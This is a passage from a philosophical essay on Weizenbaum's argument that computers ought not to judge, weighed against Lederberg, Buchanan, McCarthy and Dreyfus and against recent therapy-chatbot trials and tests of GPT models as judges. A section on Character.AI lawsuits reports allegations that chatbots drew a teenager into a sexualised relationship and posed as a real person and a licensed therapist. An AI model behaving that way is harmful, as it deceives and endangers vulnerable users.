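Some evidence supports this suspicion. Berry (2023), in *The Limits of Computation*, cites a 1962 article in which Weizenbaum wrote that anyone who makes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool some people for some time. He proposed to measure success by multiplying the percentage of people fooled by the time they took to catch on. At the start of the 1966 paper, he said he expected the illusion to end once someone explained the trick. His secretary knew she was typing to a program and still wanted to be alone with it, which could well have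 surprised him.

She was not necessarily deluded. In the final version of his review of the book, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg asked whether ELIZA's users were confused, or whether many found the exercise useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves. ELIZA also printed the conversation on paper, and people want privacy when they write a diary even though they don't think it understands them. Lederberg wanted someone to test whether such programs helped patients. Asia Times reports that studies of Woebot, a much later therapy app, found significant benefits, particularly for depression.

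Sarasin sees a contradiction in Weizenbaum's book, which describes a computer that understands nothing and then treats it as a threat to reason. But the two claims are compatible if, as Sarasin himself suggests, the machine's power comes from people's belief in it. A leader who trusted such a machine could start a war because of its output, even though it understood nothing.

Weizenbaum's third shock was that many people thought ELIZA had solved the general problem of getting computers to understand language. He had tried to say in his paper that no general solution was possible, because people understand language only in a context, and share their contexts only up to a point. "My mother takes care of me" is an ordinary thing for a child of eight to say, but it may be a cry for help if a man of forty says it. A listener has to know something about how people grow up to recognize the difference.

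### The argument from upbringing

This point about context led Weizenbaum to claim that the intelligence of any possible computer, even one far better than ELIZA, would be alien to human affairs. He did not claim that computers can never be intelligent. In his answer to McCarthy, he cited page 210 of his book, where he set no bound on their intelligence, and page 198, where he wrote that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance that computers cannot do something.

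His claim concerns the kind of intelligence a computer would have. With some gaps filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligent being learns to understand the world through its own experience of it. Weizenbaum calls this process socialization.
2. Human beings have much of this experience in common. They have human bodies, start life as helpless infants, depend on other people and know that they will die.
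3. A computer may also learn from experience, but its experience must differ from a human being's.
4. Some human concerns make full sense only to a being with a human upbringing.
5. A computer's intelligence will therefore always be alien to those concerns, however great it becomes.

An eighty-year-old widow might ask a computer whether to sell the house where she has lived for fifty years. It could work out the price, the heating bills and the distance to the nearest hospital better than any of her friends. On Weizenbaum's view, it still would not understand what leaving the house would mean to her, because it has never had a home or lost anyone. More intelligence would not help, because what the computer lacks is human experience. The argument does not apply to chess or algebra, where such experience makes no obvious difference.

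Weizenbaum did little to defend the third premise. He wrote that the difference between human and machine socialization was so obvious that even asking about it seemed "ludicrous, if indeed not obscene." *Preface*, the opening of a later book on people and computers, quotes the passage and remarks that he did not bother to answer the question. He came closer to an answer shortly before his death in 2008. According to The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, he told a panel at Davos that an artificial companion would lack something human because "she was never a child" and "has no history."

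Weizenbaum thought any nonhuman organism would share this limitation, so a brilliant visitor from another planet would have the same difficulty with the widow. The Tech's *Joseph Weizenbaum* (2008), an obituary in MIT's student newspaper, quotes his statement that "no other organism, and certainly no computer" can confront human problems in human terms.

Sarasin reports Weizenbaum as saying that artificial intelligence would never reach the human level. That is hard to reconcile with pages 198 and 210, but a passage Sarasin quotes explains the reading. Weizenbaum writes there that people can hear with a "third ear" and sense a living truth that no proof could establish, and that a computer cannot simulate this kind of understanding. He was therefore claiming a limit on only one kind of understanding. To hold this view while setting no upper limit on computer intelligence, he had to deny that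 intelligence is a single quantity. If it were, computers could eventually overtake people at everything, including understanding widows.

### Lederberg's review

Lederberg, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, wrote his review for the *New York Times Book Review*, which seems never to have printed it. Lederberg (1976), in *Weizenbaum book*, the message in which he sent the text to McCarthy, dismisses most of Weizenbaum's arguments about the limits of machines as repeated statements of personal faith. The one argument he finds persuasive is that human understanding, including compassion and judgment, depends on a lifetime's experience of being human and of "having shared love."

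Lederberg's version of the argument is more cautious than Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum said that a computer's upbringing must differ from a person's, while Lederberg said only that people were unlikely to give machines a human life, and ought not to. If engineers raised a robot in a family for twenty years, Lederberg could wait to see how it turned out, but Weizenbaum would say in advance that it had missed something, because it had not been born and had never been hungry.

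Lederberg called Weizenbaum's further suggestion, that the human brain is fundamentally beyond comprehension, "out-and-out obscurantism". He compared it to the old belief that chemistry could never explain how cells reproduce, which he thought had delayed the discovery of DNA's remarkably simple structure. The comparison is a good reason not to declare the brain a permanent mystery, but it does not affect the argument from upbringing, because a scientist could know the complete chemistry of grief without ever having lost anyone.

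He also rejected Weizenbaum's fear that successful thinking machines would lead people to treat one another as mere machines. The worst tyrannies he could find in history, including Nazism, believed firmly in a special life force and claimed more than an equal share of it for their own side. These examples show that belief in a life force does not prevent cruelty, but a mechanical view of people might still encourage it.

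### Strangers

Lederberg added that people who give others moral guidance should qualify for it on the same grounds, through a life that has taught them compassion. This raises a difficulty for Weizenbaum, because if a different upbringing makes someone's understanding alien, his argument may exclude many people as well as computers, such as a judge without children who decides custody cases or a doctor who has never been seriously ill but treats people who are dying.

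Weizenbaum accepted part of this. He wrote in the book that an American judge, however intelligent and fair-minded, could not sit in a Japanese family court, because his intelligence would be alien to the problems that arise in Japanese culture. But the judge could move to Osaka, learn the language and marry there, and after thirty years he might understand Japanese families very well. Alienness between people is therefore a matter of degree, and they can reduce it by living together, asking questions or reading one another's novels.

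Weizenbaum could answer that the judge was once a child and knows what it is to be jealous or ashamed, so he has only to learn what is particular to Japan. This is a reasonable answer, and it allows human outsiders to judge. But Weizenbaum would then have to say which shared experiences a particular decision requires, and why nothing else can take their place.

Pain is a useful test, because a few people are born unable to feel it. A doctor born this way would never know what her patients were going through. She could still learn from their faces and descriptions when to give morphine, and she might be more careful about it than colleagues who trust their own idea of how much a broken rib hurts. If so, she can treat pain well without knowing what it feels like.

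Courts sometimes prefer a stranger, too. A judge steps aside if the defendant is a relative, and a lawyer may object to a juror who has been a victim of the same kind of crime. But few people would want a jury whose members had never been afraid of anything. Some distance from the people in a case can improve a decision, and the argument from upbringing doesn't establish how much distance is too much.

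### Learning from human writing

Berry compares ELIZA with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI launched in 2022. He finds that users of both tend to read more understanding into the words than is there. He also argues that a conversational interface hides what lies behind it, which in ChatGPT's case includes the writing of perhaps millions of people who did not know about or agree to this use of their work.

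The comparison between ELIZA and language models is convincing about users, because the ELIZA effect depends on what people believe and hardly at all on how a program works. It is less convincing about the programs themselves. The largest ELIZA dictionary in 1966 had about fifty keywords, and DOCTOR contained only a label or two about mothers. A language model is trained on text that includes what people have written about their mothers' deaths. Berry mentions this training mainly as a form of exploitation, but it also bears on whether the model's intelligence is alien.

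A language model's training does not undermine Weizenbaum's third premise, since the model has never had a mother. But it weakens the fourth, that some concerns make full sense only to a being with a human upbringing, because people have written down much of what their upbringing taught them and often rely on such writing themselves. A historian who has never gone without food for more than a day can still understand a good deal about a famine from letters and diaries.

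A defender of Weizenbaum would point out that the historian has been hungry. She uses that experience to understand a much worse one, while the model can only relate the diary to other texts. Parents also teach a child much through touch and tone of voice that they never write down. These replies show that reading is a poorer education than living, but not that it is too poor for a model to give the widow good advice about her house.

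Weizenbaum's claim depends on what it means to understand a concern "in human terms". If it means knowing grief at first hand, a model trained only on text does not understand the widow, and no answer it gives could show otherwise. Its advice might still be good, just as a doctor who feels no pain might still give the right dose. If understanding means responding to the widow as a sensible friend would, a model may learn enough from text, and only trials can settle whether it does. Weizenbaum's "always" is therefore justified only if understanding requires first-hand experience. But a lack of such experience does not show that computers will decide human affairs badly. To argue for keeping them out of those affairs, he needed his separate claim that some decisions are wrong to hand over even to a machine that makes them well.

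## Weizenbaum's claim that computers ought not to judge

Weizenbaum claimed on page 227 of *Computer Power and Human Reason* that computers ought not to judge. He conceded that they can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments. In a line that *Judging Computation* quotes, he added that they can also "flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than the most patient human being. He meant that a computer's ability to produce a verdict does not settle whether people should ask it for one.

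### Correct decisions on unacceptable bases

A court that decided cases by tossing a coin, convicting on heads and acquitting on tails, would often be right. Suppose a defendant did commit the burglary he is charged with, and the coin comes up heads. The verdict is correct, but he still has grounds for complaint, because nothing he did affected it. An appeal court would quash the conviction without asking whether he was guilty.

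In 1977 the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a case that is harder to dismiss as unreliable than a coin toss. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid to get in. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, with no evidence except these numbers. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1%, and a civil court asks only whether a claim is more likely true than false. Most people still think he should win. If only ten of the 1,000 had paid, a ruling against him would have a 99% chance of being right, but the evidence would be the same even if he had bought a ticket.

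Cases like this support Weizenbaum's view that a court may reject a basis for decision that usually gives correct results, but not his stronger claim that computers decide "always and necessarily" on such bases. A program that checked the ticket stubs and the witnesses' statements would be using the same evidence as a judge, so Weizenbaum needed to explain what would be wrong with its decision.

### Buchanan's reconstruction

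Buchanan tried to find the explanation in the rest of the book. In his review he condensed it into two premises and a conclusion, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, or to cause others to do so.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience no language can describe.
3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

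Weizenbaum did not answer the argument. He told Buchanan in a message that September that the review was deep enough to deserve a carefully written answer, but that he would not find the time to write one (Weizenbaum, 1976).

Buchanan doubted that the rule about whole persons holds everywhere. Voters, for example, want the people who count their ballots to treat them as anonymous. Weizenbaum allowed for some of this in his response to McCarthy, where he wrote that a surgeon could not cut into living flesh without some psychological distance, but should still see the patient as a whole person "somewhere in his inner being." On this reading, the rule permits much impersonal treatment, as long as somebody sees the whole person. A hospital could let a program read the X-rays if a doctor who knew the patient decided whether to operate.

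The premise about understanding depends heavily on the word "fully". A judge who has spent one morning with a burglar does not fully understand him either. As with his argument from upbringing, Weizenbaum would have to say how much understanding a decision requires. Buchanan warned that someone who took this argument far enough would prefer the worst human decision-makers to the best possible program.

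Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that anyone who decides a person's case without fully understanding the person treats them as less than whole. This seems false. An emergency doctor who stops a stranger's bleeding does not demean him, though she knows almost nothing about his life. She would demean him if she could easily learn something that mattered to his treatment and did not bother. Since a program cannot be negligent in this way, the complaint has to be about the people who installed it. If a court lets a computer program decide burglars' cases and no official ever looks at them, the officials have decided that these defendants are not worth anyone's attention. That objection would remain if the program improved, but it would not apply to a court whose judges used the program and still heard each defendant.

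*Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a sympathetic review, explains more clearly what a program leaves out. A program can add apples and oranges only after somebody has decided to count both as fruit, and the rules of addition don't settle that decision. The toy sentencing procedure likewise left the clerk to decide whether a theft at fifteen counted. Angus complains, however, that Weizenbaum describes calculation at length and says little about the judgment that should replace it. Weizenbaum stresses that people understand things within a context, such as a family or a culture. But if judgment never went beyond that context, nobody could use it to criticise a court whose customs were unjust.

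### Programs nobody understands

Weizenbaum also had an argument that does not depend on whole persons. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, an essay in *Science*, Weizenbaum (1972) praised Dendral, a chemistry program that Buchanan had helped to write, and Mathlab, a mathematics program. Both rested on explicit theories. Unless Mathlab has a bug, a user who thinks it has given a wrong answer is disagreeing with a piece of mathematics, and can look it up.

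The systems that selected bombing targets in Vietnam had no such theory behind them. Teams of programmers had patched them together over many years, and most of those programmers had left by the time officers relied on the systems. Weizenbaum concluded that nobody knew the criteria the systems used or could safely change those criteria.

An invented example shows how a computer system can make decisions that no one can explain. In 1966 a programmer has a targeting system classify any ten trucks parked together as a military convoy. Two years later a colleague bases the rules for finding fuel depots on the convoy rule. In 1970 a village where farmers park their trucks on market days appears on the target list. An officer asks why, but no one knows. When a technician deletes the rule about trucks, the system stops finding fuel depots.

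When Weizenbaum was a boy, his father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written". But Weizenbaum could read what was written, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. Nobody could do that with the Pentagon's systems, which in effect had no authors, so Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility had "altogether evaporated".

Taken literally, this claim is no more true than Anders's remark that computers assume responsibility, and Weizenbaum himself says later in the essay that computer scientists are responsible for what they do. His point about reasons is stronger. A general who bombs the village can say that the list has usually been right, but he cannot say why this village was on it, so the villagers are given no reason that they could dispute.

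In his review, Lederberg (1976) was less worried about such programs. He expected that some hard problems would need programs that grew beyond what their programmers had written. He wrote that people should treat such a program as another experiment, "to be validated only by experience," rather than trust it because its designers were clever. Doctors already rely on experience in this way when they use drugs that work for unknown reasons.

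Experience is a good test of a weather forecast, because everyone can see whether it rained, but a poor test of a target list. Aerial photographs can show that the bombs hit the trucks, but not that the trucks were a fair target. The mistakes people learn from can also do serious damage. Weizenbaum mentions a programming error in September 1971 that destroyed 117 weather balloons at once, and he feared that a similar error could launch nuclear missiles.

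The argument about incomprehensible programs applies beyond war. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as tasks that Weizenbaum would not give to computers. It gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works without knowing why it made a particular move. This matters more in a law case than in chess, because a person sent to prison is owed a reason for the decision.

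Human judges, however, do not always give their real reasons. D'Amato calls them "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results". An appeal court deals with this by checking whether the written reasons support the sentence, whatever the judge's real motives, and it could check a program's written reasons in the same way. Weizenbaum's is therefore a good argument for requiring both people and machines to give reasons that others can check. To exclude computers, he would have to show that no program could meet this requirement, but he himself cited Dendral and Mathlab as programs that came close.

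### The imperialism of instrumental reason

Weizenbaum called his last chapter "Against the Imperialism of Instrumental Reason". He used "imperialism" to mean the spread of instrumental reason into questions where it does not belong. In one example from his 1972 essay, an ordinary person might ask whether anyone needs the huge data banks being planned, while a technologist asks what electronics would make them safe. The technologist has replaced the question of whether the data banks are good with the question of whether they will work.

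His main example in the book comes from the Vietnam War. According to the University of St Andrews' summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some scientists wanted to stop the carpet bombing but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead. In the Pentagon Papers' account of the episode, 47 scientists studied the bombing of North Vietnam for the Defense Department in the summer of 1966 and found that it had no measurable effect on the flow of men and supplies to the south. They proposed a barrier of sensors and mines across the supply routes, which they estimated would need about 20 million small mines a month.

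The scientists could reasonably argue that officials who ignored moral appeals might listen to engineers, and that a barrier might kill fewer people than the bombers did. The government built part of the barrier and went on bombing, but Weizenbaum's criticism does not depend on how the plan turned out. The scientists objected only that the bombing did not work, so they would have had no grounds to object if the air force had found a way to make it work, for example with more accurate bombs. Someone who thought it wrong to bomb villages would still have objected.

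Lederberg complained that it was hard to discuss policy with someone who "categorically rejects" instrumental reason in human affairs. Weizenbaum's response to McCarthy suggests a milder position. Weizenbaum wrote that the main point of his book was that no single way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from computing, science, religion or politics. He also wanted people to find ways of reducing the harms of technology they thought too great, which is itself a search for means to an end.

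Weizenbaum did not explain why this way of thinking had spread so far. Angus, who noticed the omission, knew of only one hypothesis, the Frankfurt School's idea that people who put a price on everything for sale get used to treating unlike things as quantities of the same thing. Without some such explanation, Weizenbaum could only urge individual scientists to refuse certain work, and he could not explain why so few did.

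### McCarthy's replies

According to Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum disagreed. He wrote, in a passage quoted in *Anti-computing* (Bassett, 2021), that people know some things "by virtue of having a human body" or because other people have treated them as human beings.

In *Book-review complaint*, a letter defending the book, the physicist Greenberger (1977) argued that McCarthy and his colleagues had made their position impossible to refute, because if a critic names a human quality that no computer could model, they reply that people have no such quality. This is a fair description of a dogmatic modeller, but a critic could still answer McCarthy's question by naming something that judges demonstrably use and that nobody can put into a program.

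Even if a judge could tell a computer everything she knew, that would not settle whether computers ought to judge. The computer might pass the same sentences she would, but an inquiry into a bad sentence would still need a person to question.

The two men did agree that computers should not do a task that nobody should do. Weizenbaum later turned this into a minimum rule for computer scientists, which Fuchs-Kittowski (2023) reports: "Don't use computers to do what people ought not do." The rule does not settle whether computers should be used in courts or psychotherapy, because both men thought that people ought to do that work.

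McCarthy thought that a computer psychotherapist would be moral if it cured people, though he doubted that computer science could produce one that did. He wanted people to discuss such machines in terms of costs and benefits once they existed, and he objected to Weizenbaum's habit of calling proposals obscene. Buchanan objected similarly to Weizenbaum's suggestion that the duty to protect life was reason enough to halt some research and did not need to be stated. He replied that the public cannot make informed decisions if scientists refuse to give their reasons, and that knowing a scientist has consulted his inner voice does not make anyone safer.

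Weizenbaum did give a reason why computers should not practice psychotherapy. He pointed out in his response that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient and, he thought, the surgeon as well. Computer therapy, he argued, would damage the patient's picture of himself. No one should lead a patient to regard himself as a mere object, and Weizenbaum feared that treatment by a computer "necessarily induces just this kind of self-image". He also thought it would spread a view of human beings that would greatly damage the whole culture.

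The comparison with lobotomy shows that relieving symptoms is not all that matters. But surgeons could see the damage that lobotomy did, while Weizenbaum only predicted the damage to self-image. Researchers could test part of his moral claim by asking patients how they see themselves before and after treatment. He made the claim harder to test by adding that he could not see how such a system could cure anyone in a "sufficiently encompassing" sense of the word, because no trial could change his mind if a cure by computer does not count as a cure.

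Bassett gives a reason to doubt the prediction. Carl Rogers, the therapist whose style ELIZA imitated, wanted patients to understand themselves and direct their own lives. He publicly opposed the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to improve people's behaviour by changing the conditions around them. Bassett thinks some users may have gained insight from telling ELIZA stories about themselves, although the program understood none of them. A patient who spends an hour describing her own life is not obviously learning to regard herself as an object.

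### Therapy chatbots on trial

In 1976 McCarthy and Weizenbaum argued about a machine therapist that did not exist. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* begins with an engineer's post about a chatbot made by her own employer. She had never tried therapy before, she wrote, "but this is probably it?" Weizenbaum had worried that people who used the machine might respond this way and start to think that therapy is whatever the machine does.

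*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomized trial of a therapy chatbot built on a language model. A team at Dartmouth College had trained the chatbot, Therabot, on conversations written to show good therapeutic practice. The researchers recruited 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

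The researchers measured symptoms after four and eight weeks. After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by about six points on a 27-point scale among Therabot's users, and by fewer than three points among people on the waiting list. The difference between the groups was 0.85 to 0.90 standard deviations for depression, 0.79 to 0.84 for anxiety and 0.63 to 0.82 for concerns about weight and body shape. A standard deviation measures how much people's results vary, and by convention a difference of 0.8 is large.

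This is good news by McCarthy's standard, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. The trial does not show how Therabot compares with a human therapist, or how much of the benefit came from just having something to talk to. Staff also read the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as talk of suicide, and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The results therefore apply to a chatbot under human supervision, which is closer to what Buchanan wanted than to what Weizenbaum feared.

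Another trial from 2025 did compare a chatbot with human therapists. Spytska studied 104 women with anxiety disorders in Ukrainian war zones. Those who saw a therapist three times a week improved by 45% to 50% on two anxiety scales, and those who used a chatbot called Friend improved by 30% to 35%. But the chatbot was available at any hour to women who might otherwise have had nobody. Weizenbaum could reply that a shortage of therapists is a political problem, and that a cheap program lets a government avoid training more of them. That may be true, but training therapists takes time, and women in war zones need help now.

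Both trials address McCarthy's question of whether the treatment works, but neither measured whether patients came to see themselves as objects. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients usually rate their bond with a human therapist. This counts a little against Weizenbaum, since people who felt like objects would probably not describe the relationship so warmly, though he would have called the bond the same delusion he saw in ELIZA's users.

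Trials of this size also tend to miss rare but serious harms. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be about a 90% chance (0.999^106) that none of the 106 users in a trial would be harmed. At the same rate, it would harm 1,000 people in a million.

The allegations against Character.AI concern harm of this kind. The company let people talk to invented characters, many created by other users, and did not sell the service as treatment. In October 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued it over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its characters. Her complaint alleged that the chatbots had drawn him into a sexualised relationship and presented themselves as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the company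 and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle her case and several others. No court had decided whether the chatbots caused the boy's death.

Lawsuits cannot show how common such harm is, because people don't sue over conversations that helped them, but they bear on Weizenbaum's argument about responsibility. Garcia found someone to sue, so responsibility had not evaporated. But a human therapist who treated a child this way could lose her licence, and her colleagues or supervisor might have noticed before that. The early argument in Garcia's case was partly about whether the chatbot's words were a product or protected speech, a question nobody would need to ask about a therapist's treatment of a patient.

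### Models and federal judges

In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago tested OpenAI's model GPT-4o as a judge. They repeated an experiment in which other researchers had asked 31 American federal judges to decide a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The case had four versions, which varied in whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Comparing decisions across the versions shows whether sympathy or precedent influences the person or program deciding.

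Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Professional judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken the same test resembled the model. Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like the judges, but none worked.

A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), asked GPT-5 which state's law should govern a car accident, a problem that 61 federal judges had faced in another experiment. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. This time neither the judges nor the model favoured the more sympathetic party.

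Whether these models "work" depends on what judging is for. If a judge's job is to follow the law as written, GPT-5 did it better than professional judges. If the job includes bending the law to fit an unusual case, as Aristotle thought, some of the judges' departures from the rule may have been good judgment, and we can't distinguish those from mistakes using the experiments. Somebody has to choose a standard, on grounds other than the scores, before the scores can be used to assess how well the models judge.

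The results are awkward for Weizenbaum's phrase about bases that no human being should accept, because every lawyer accepts precedent as a basis. A defendant who lost his appeal because the judge disliked him would have a much better complaint than one who lost because earlier cases were against him. Weizenbaum could say that GPT-4o does not follow precedent as a judge does, because it has no idea what a war crime is. But this returns to the claim that machine intelligence is alien, which has little to do with whether the grounds of the decision were good.

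Weizenbaum's concern about responsibility is harder to answer with experiments of this sort, because nobody in them went to prison or had to defend a ruling. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia came closer in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), which asked members of the public to rate the fairness of different procedures. Respondents rated human judges as fairer than machines, but the gap narrowed if the machine's procedure included a hearing and a decision that people could interpret. This measures what people will accept, whereas Weizenbaum was writing about what they should accept. Still, he would have recognised the two features that helped, a hearing for the defendant and reasons the defendant can dispute.

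A court could try to meet Weizenbaum's objection by having a model draft each ruling and a judge sign it. Buchanan's test for a competent manager would require the judge to understand the basis of the model's decisions and to be able and willing to override them. A judge who receives 40 drafts in an eight-hour day has twelve minutes for each, including reading the file. She may be legally responsible for all 40 rulings, but she will have judged only those she had enough time to consider rejecting.

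## The reply that judgment is calculation nobody has written down

McCarthy thought people could tell a computer everything judges knew. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave critics a reason to doubt this. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell." A judge may therefore know things that she cannot tell anyone, including a computer.

Computationalists hold that thinking, including judgment, is a form of computation. They can accept Polanyi's fact and reply that the judge is still calculating, following steps that nobody has yet written down.

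### Knowledge that people cannot state

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, used cycling as an example. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to explain how, though a physicist can explain it. When the bicycle starts to fall to one side, the rider steers that way, along a curve whose tightness is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. At 20 kilometres an hour, the curve needs to be only a quarter as tight as at 10. Few cyclists know this rule, and a beginner who memorised it would still fall off.

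Polanyi's explanation was that people rely on some things in order to attend to others. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail and relies on the feel of the handle in her palm. If she attends to her palm instead, she may well miss. Polanyi thought people could describe what they attend to but were often unsure or unaware of what they rely on. A magistrate may attend to whether a witness is lying and rely on a pause or a change of tone that she could not name afterwards. She may also be wrong about the witness, because the grounds she cannot state may be bad ones.

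Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, pointed out that the rule about curves in the cycling example describes what a successful rider achieves, but not what goes on in her brain. Planets also move according to differential equations without solving them.

### Dreyfus on relevance

Simon had claimed that as psychologists came to understand people's rules of thumb, "intuition" and "judgment" would begin to lose their mystery. Dreyfus (1965) replied in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for RAND, that people do three things no program could do: keep many facts at the edge of their attention, tell what is essential from what is not, and tolerate ambiguity.

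In his 1972 book he asked how anyone tells which facts matter. One of his examples, which the philosopher Charles Taylor had worked out in detail, is a bet on a horse race. A gambler normally looks at a horse's age, past races and jockey. One morning she reads in the obituaries that the mother of the favourite's jockey died the day before, so she bets against the favourite. A programmer might have stored the fact that bereaved people often do less than their best, but would be unlikely to have filed it under horse racing. If the program had to check every fact about the jockey, including his second cousin's election as dogcatcher, it would never finish.

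Ordinary sentences raise the same difficulty. In a story about a child looking for his toy box, "The box was in the pen" refers to a playpen. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel used the sentence to argue that machines would never translate well. A programmer could add the fact that toy boxes do not fit inside fountain pens, but Dreyfus observed that the same words, whispered in a James Bond film, might refer to a fountain pen.

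His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A skilled person responds to the few facts that matter in a situation, out of an unlimited number that might.
2. Which facts matter, and what they mean, depends on the situation. No fact has the same importance in every situation.
3. A program that selects facts by rule must therefore identify the situation first.
4. It can do so only from other facts. It needs a further rule to select those, and that rule depends on a wider situation.
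5. The rules go on without end unless they stop at facts with a fixed importance, which line 2 excludes.
6. A program that applies rules to separate facts therefore cannot do what a skilled person does.

A card reader responds directly to a hole in a card, so it escapes Kant's regress of rules, as the park gate does. But the hole means the same thing whatever else is happening, while Dreyfus thought that the meaning of facts in human life depends on the situation.

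Dreyfus thought people avoid the regress because they are always in some situation. Their bodies, needs and past experience shape their sense of what matters, which they carry from one moment to the next. Someone among thugs sees the bulge in a man's pocket as a threat, without listing the facts and inferring that she is in danger. He concluded that behaviour can be orderly even when no rules govern it.

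### Rules that nobody can find

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the foundation for the theory of computing, had already considered an objection of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He imagined a driver who knows to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but then sees both at once because of a fault. No list of rules could cover every such case, so, according to the objection, people cannot be machines.

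Turing replied that "rules" has two meanings here. A rule of conduct is an instruction that a person can follow or ignore, such as stopping at red. A law of behaviour describes what someone will do, such as squeak when pinched. The driver has no rule of conduct for the broken light, but some law of behaviour may still determine that she brakes. Failing to find such laws does not show that there are none. Turing had written a small program that took any sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the next one.

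In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, imagined a sealed machine that sorts cubes into two stacks. He expected that observers would easily find approximate descriptions of its method, but might never learn exactly how it recognised a cube. An observer who did not know that a program was running the machine might announce that no program could imitate it.

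These examples show that rules could exist even if nobody can state them, but not that they do exist. Dreyfus asked why people should assume that laws of behaviour exist until somebody proves otherwise. He granted that the human body obeys the laws of physics and that a computer could in principle calculate its movements. But he said that such a computer would be solving equations about a nervous system, not using rules to reason about a jockey.

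He also suspected that the calculation was physically impossible, and cited Hans Bremermann's estimate of the most data that a gram of matter can process in a second. This is a weak reason, because the limit applies to living matter as well, so a computer a thousand times as heavy as a brain would have a limit a thousand times higher.

Given what Dreyfus grants about physics, the magistrate's brain could be a fixed mechanism, in which case she is calculating even when she senses a lie. He argues against the narrower claim that she thinks by applying rules to separate facts, and Turing offered no evidence for that claim.

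### Intuition as recognition

Simon looked for evidence in chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. Masters could also reconstruct a position almost perfectly after looking at it for five seconds.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player saw a board for five seconds and then tried to reproduce it. On five positions from the middle of real games, each with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly on average on the first attempt, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had on the real positions.

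The master therefore did not just have a better memory. Chase and Simon proposed that he saw familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks, such as a castled king behind its pawns. If short-term memory holds about five items, and each is a group of four or five pieces, a master can remember 20 pieces or more.

Chase and Simon also filmed the players copying boards that stayed in view, to find where one group of pieces ended and the next began. Pieces that a player placed after a single glance rarely came more than two seconds apart, so they treated a longer pause in the memory test as the start of a new group.

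The master was not simply remembering published games either. In a further test with nine positions from master games, he recognised four and placed 83% of the pieces correctly on those, but he also placed 79% correctly on the other five.

On this account, years of practice turn slow reasoning into fast perception, and a master is right to say that he "sees" the good move, because a familiar pattern brings a plausible move to mind. Simon and another colleague estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 patterns, which would explain why no master can write them all down. In 1992 Simon wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition."

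Three players are a very small sample, and one of the results needed correcting. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, found that better players do have some advantage on random boards. This still fits the theory, since a few familiar groups of pieces will turn up by chance. More seriously, the three-player experiment tested memory for positions, not the choice of moves.

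The results also fit Dreyfus's claim that good players see where to look before they work anything out. The master complained that he could not get the "sense" of a position in the middle of an exchange of pieces. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a mathematician, later had the international master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers that someone read to him about once a second. Kaplan still held his own against a slightly weaker master. He can hardly have been working through the moves consciously, but his brain may still have been matching patterns.

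Dreyfus and Simon therefore disagreed less about whether experts recognise situations than about how. Simon thought a chess player builds up the position from pieces and groups of pieces, and matches these with ones stored in memory. Dreyfus thought the player grasps the whole position first. Chess favours Simon's account, because the rules fix in advance what can matter in a game, and they exclude things like the weight of the pieces and events outside the game.

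### Formulas that beat experts

Some psychologists asked whether a formula could do better than experts, leaving aside how experts think. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl distinguish two ways of combining information about a person. In the clinical method, somebody thinks it over informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation produces the answer.

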